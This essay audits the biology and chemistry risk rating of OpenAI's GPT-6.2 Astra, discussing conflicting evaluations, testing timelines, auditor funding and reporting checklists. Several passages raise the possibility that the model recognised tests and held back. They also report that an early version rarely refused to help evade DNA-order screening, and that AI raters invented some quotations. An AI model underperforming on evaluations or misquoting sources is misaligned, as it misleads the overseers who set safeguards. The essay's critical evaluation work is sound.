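OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rated the model Critical for cybersecurity but only High, the level below, for biology and chemistry. The biology and chemistry rating is the better one to audit, because if it is wrong, the model was wrongly cleared of the Critical level. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework reserved that level in biology for a model that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or that could complete the whole process of making a biological threat without people.

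Published results for GPT-6.2 Astra conflict. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that it did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's tests for the High level and slightly better on those for the Critical level. The outside tester Sequitur Research found large improvements, while two leading experts found the model weak at thinking up threats. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes and no distinct jump in ability.

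The audit below uses SecureBio's summary and the parts of the card that commentators have quoted or described. Its open questions are for an auditor to pursue, starting with the full card and SecureBio's technical report. These questions don't prove that OpenAI left anything out.

| Criterion and question | Published evidence | Still to establish | Could the answer change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
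| Validity: do the tests show that Astra lacks Critical abilities? | Conflicting results from OpenAI and outside testers | Why they conflict, and what score would have meant Critical | Yes |
| Absence of bias: are the tests as hard for Astra as for an equally able model? | Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra | Whether it does worse on tasks it recognises as tests | Yes, if it held back |
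| Access: could testers reach its full ability? | SecureBio tested a version without biological safeguards | What tools, computing time and further training each tester used | Yes, if more effort raised the scores |
| Administration: did the testers have the right model and enough time? | SecureBio received launch candidates 11 days before release | How many runs each result rests on, and whether the final model matched | Probably only the release date |
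| Social consequences: who bears the cost of an error? | Safeguards for the High level, and planning for the Critical level | How much legitimate research the safeguards block | The safeguards, but not the level |

The row on bias matters for OpenAI's results, which suggest little progress since GPT-6 Astra. That comparison is valid only if both models tried equally hard. If the newer model more often recognises a test and holds back, it will score lower than an equally able model that doesn't notice. This is much like item bias, with the bias coming from the model's reaction to the test. thezvi thinks Astra probably held back, whether or not it chose to. The evidence is thin, since Sequitur may have used different tasks or better elicitation. Testers could check by exchanging tasks and rerunning them with the same tools.

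Some of the biology tests are too small or too artificial to be conclusive. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of an exploratory test in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, an average of three each. If results from the same academic have a correlation of 0.5, the 21 provide about as much information as 10 independent results. In another exploratory test, Sequitur had Astra modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, but only in simulation. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues showed that success on computer-based tasks can be a poor predictor of success in the laboratory.

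How much the disagreement matters depends on how much weight the auditor gives each result. Suppose the auditor starts with a 5% chance that Astra is at the Critical level, and OpenAI would act on anything above 10%. If Sequitur's finding is three times as likely for a Critical model as for a lesser one, the chance rises to about 14%, and OpenAI should act. If the experts' low opinion is half as likely for a Critical model as for a lesser one, the chance then falls to about 7%, below the threshold. The auditor would have to learn why the testers disagreed before signing off on the result.

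A Critical finding probably wouldn't have stopped the release, because OpenAI had already released models at that level for cybersecurity. But OpenAI would have needed stronger biological safeguards before and during deployment, and perhaps a delay. An auditor could reasonably have accepted the release on condition that OpenAI treated the model as possibly Critical in biology until it had explained the conflicting results.

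### Evidence that developers can't publish

Publishing every detail of a bioweapons test could help attackers or spoil the test. STREAM lets a developer leave out hazardous details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and the body confirms this in the report. Reed and colleagues add that readers could learn a good deal about a test's difficulty from one partly redacted example question, while the rest stays private.

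Readers then have to trust the independent body, so they need to know what it has confirmed. Confirming that it received the questions is much weaker than confirming that it read them and that they measure the right ability. A useful confirmation would also include how long the reviewers had and what they were not shown.

Commercial secrets raise the same problem. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes regulators would get the full one. This works in other industries, but because only a few people see the sensitive material, nobody else can spot their mistakes. If a government classifies the whole test, even this limited check may be impossible.

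### Three weeks before release

SecureBio received Astra on 26 October, 22 days before OpenAI released it. SecureBio gave OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated launch candidates on 6 November, and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

The schedule was long enough to fix one problem. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version of Astra rarely refused to help evade the screening of DNA orders. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix restored a second layer of protection. OpenAI would have found it much harder to deal with a late discovery that Astra had Critical abilities in four days.

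STREAM asks developers to report how long they allowed for interpreting results before deployment. This may embarrass a company that set a short deadline, but it doesn't give testers more time. A required minimum period after they receive the final version would. However, if every change restarted this period, developers would have a reason to avoid late safety fixes such as the one SecureBio prompted. The rule could exempt changes that only strengthen safeguards, subject to a quick retest.

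Auditors can also do time-consuming work in advance. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's decision-making, and new checks after each major release or incident. They want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. Working in advance saves time before a release, but only if the company reports changes promptly.

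A new test may take far longer to write than to run. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break through it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The median attempt cost $168, so all 12 cost about $2,000.

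Even with that much preparation, the test had a configuration error that gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. UK AISI describes its results as a minimum of what the models can do, but the error raised the scores. This didn't affect OpenAI's classification, since the company had already placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A similar error in a test of a model just below a threshold could have wrongly placed it above the threshold.

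### Too few models for statistics

The usual checks for item bias need hundreds of test takers, and an auditor may have only a few frontier models. Experts can instead read each task and look for requirements unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a file format that only one company's tools handle well.

Auditors can also experiment on a single model by changing the wording, the tools or the order of the tasks and checking whether the score changes. STREAM gives credit for results under alternative conditions, which these experiments could provide.

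Neither expert review nor changing the tools can show that a test is free of bias. Experts may not recognise a task that happens to resemble one developer's training data, and changing the tools won't reveal it. An auditor should therefore report a comparison between developers with less confidence than a finding about one model, and avoid basing decisions on small differences between developers.

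### Who pays the auditor

An auditor with five large developers as equal clients would lose a fifth of its income by offending one of them. Even without explicit pressure from a client, the auditor may choose a milder word or decide that a doubtful result isn't worth another week of testing.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Disclosure is the easiest of these measures, and the low integrity scores in Audit Cards suggest that it would change current practice. But readers can't judge from disclosure alone whether the auditor's conclusions are wrong.

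A stronger arrangement would have developers pay into a common fund and a public body assign the auditors. No company could then dismiss an auditor for a bad report. The fund would need protection from political pressure, since a government that chose the auditors could favour some companies over others. Few people are qualified to do the audits, and many of them have worked for the companies they would audit.

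Auditors can depend on developers for access as well as money. Even an auditor paid from a neutral fund needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, unless the law requires access. This problem is becoming urgent in the United States, where the six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026.

### When the criteria conflict

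Adding up points hides which criteria a developer met. Suppose one developer satisfies 20 of STREAM's criteria but says nothing about elicitation, while another satisfies 16, including all those on elicitation. The first has the higher total, but if both developers' models scored low on a dangerous ability, only the second model's low score is good evidence of safety.

An auditor could set a minimum score for each essential checklist item instead of for the total. Which items are essential depends on the evaluation's result. Elicitation matters most when the model scores low, while leaked questions and lenient grading are bigger concerns when it scores high.

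Minimum requirements can't resolve every conflict. Giving a developer time to dispute a result is fairer to the developer, but it can leave customers waiting or, if the model is already on sale, leave the public exposed to its risks. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors, such as a wrong model version or a miscounted score, through a set procedure without influencing the conclusions. Regulators would still have to decide how much delay is acceptable, which depends on how they weigh a company's losses against other people's safety. They could at least decide which takes priority before they know whose model the decision will affect.

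### Full marks for a bad test

A company can satisfy a checklist without measuring anything useful. With STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues tried to make this harder by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, STREAM asks about the question writers' experience and whether anyone independently reviewed the answers, instead of asking whether a report describes how the developer made the test.

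Specific questions are also easier to audit consistently. Caban also had three AI models code the 55 surveyed papers. The four raters' chance-corrected agreement was 0.83 on which measure of agreement a paper reported, but only 0.54 on whether that measure suited the study. A checklist of factual questions will therefore look more reliable, although the harder questions are often more important.

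In the same exercise, the AI raters had to quote the sentence they based each answer on, and 8 to 10% of their quotations did not appear in the paper. So an auditor who uses AI to read system cards needs to check the quotations.

Consistent grading can also be misleading. Caban describes a rule that marks an answer about the capital of France as correct if it contains the word "Paris". The rule gives the same verdict every time, but it would accept an answer stating that Paris is not the capital. Sometimes the ability being tested is too vague to grade. In one study Caban cites, three psychiatrists who rated AI answers on mental health agreed less than chance would predict. In such cases, Caban advises defining the ability better rather than lowering the standard.

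Auditors can catch false or fragile results by rerunning a random sample. If 10% of a developer's reported results are wrong, rerunning 20 of them has an 88% chance of finding at least one error. If 2% are wrong, the chance is 33%. But rerunning a bad test reproduces the bad result, so to check validity, auditors have to use their own tasks or compare the scores with evidence from outside the test, such as a laboratory trial.

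How much the checklists help their readers is also uncertain. *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes another reporting format, acknowledges that the format's usefulness still needs evidence and recommends studying whether readers can find the test conditions and recognise unsupported claims. Regulators could run a similar trial before making any checklist compulsory, giving auditors mock system cards with planted faults, such as a missing elicitation method or a cut score chosen after the results came in, and counting how many of the faults each checklist helps them find.
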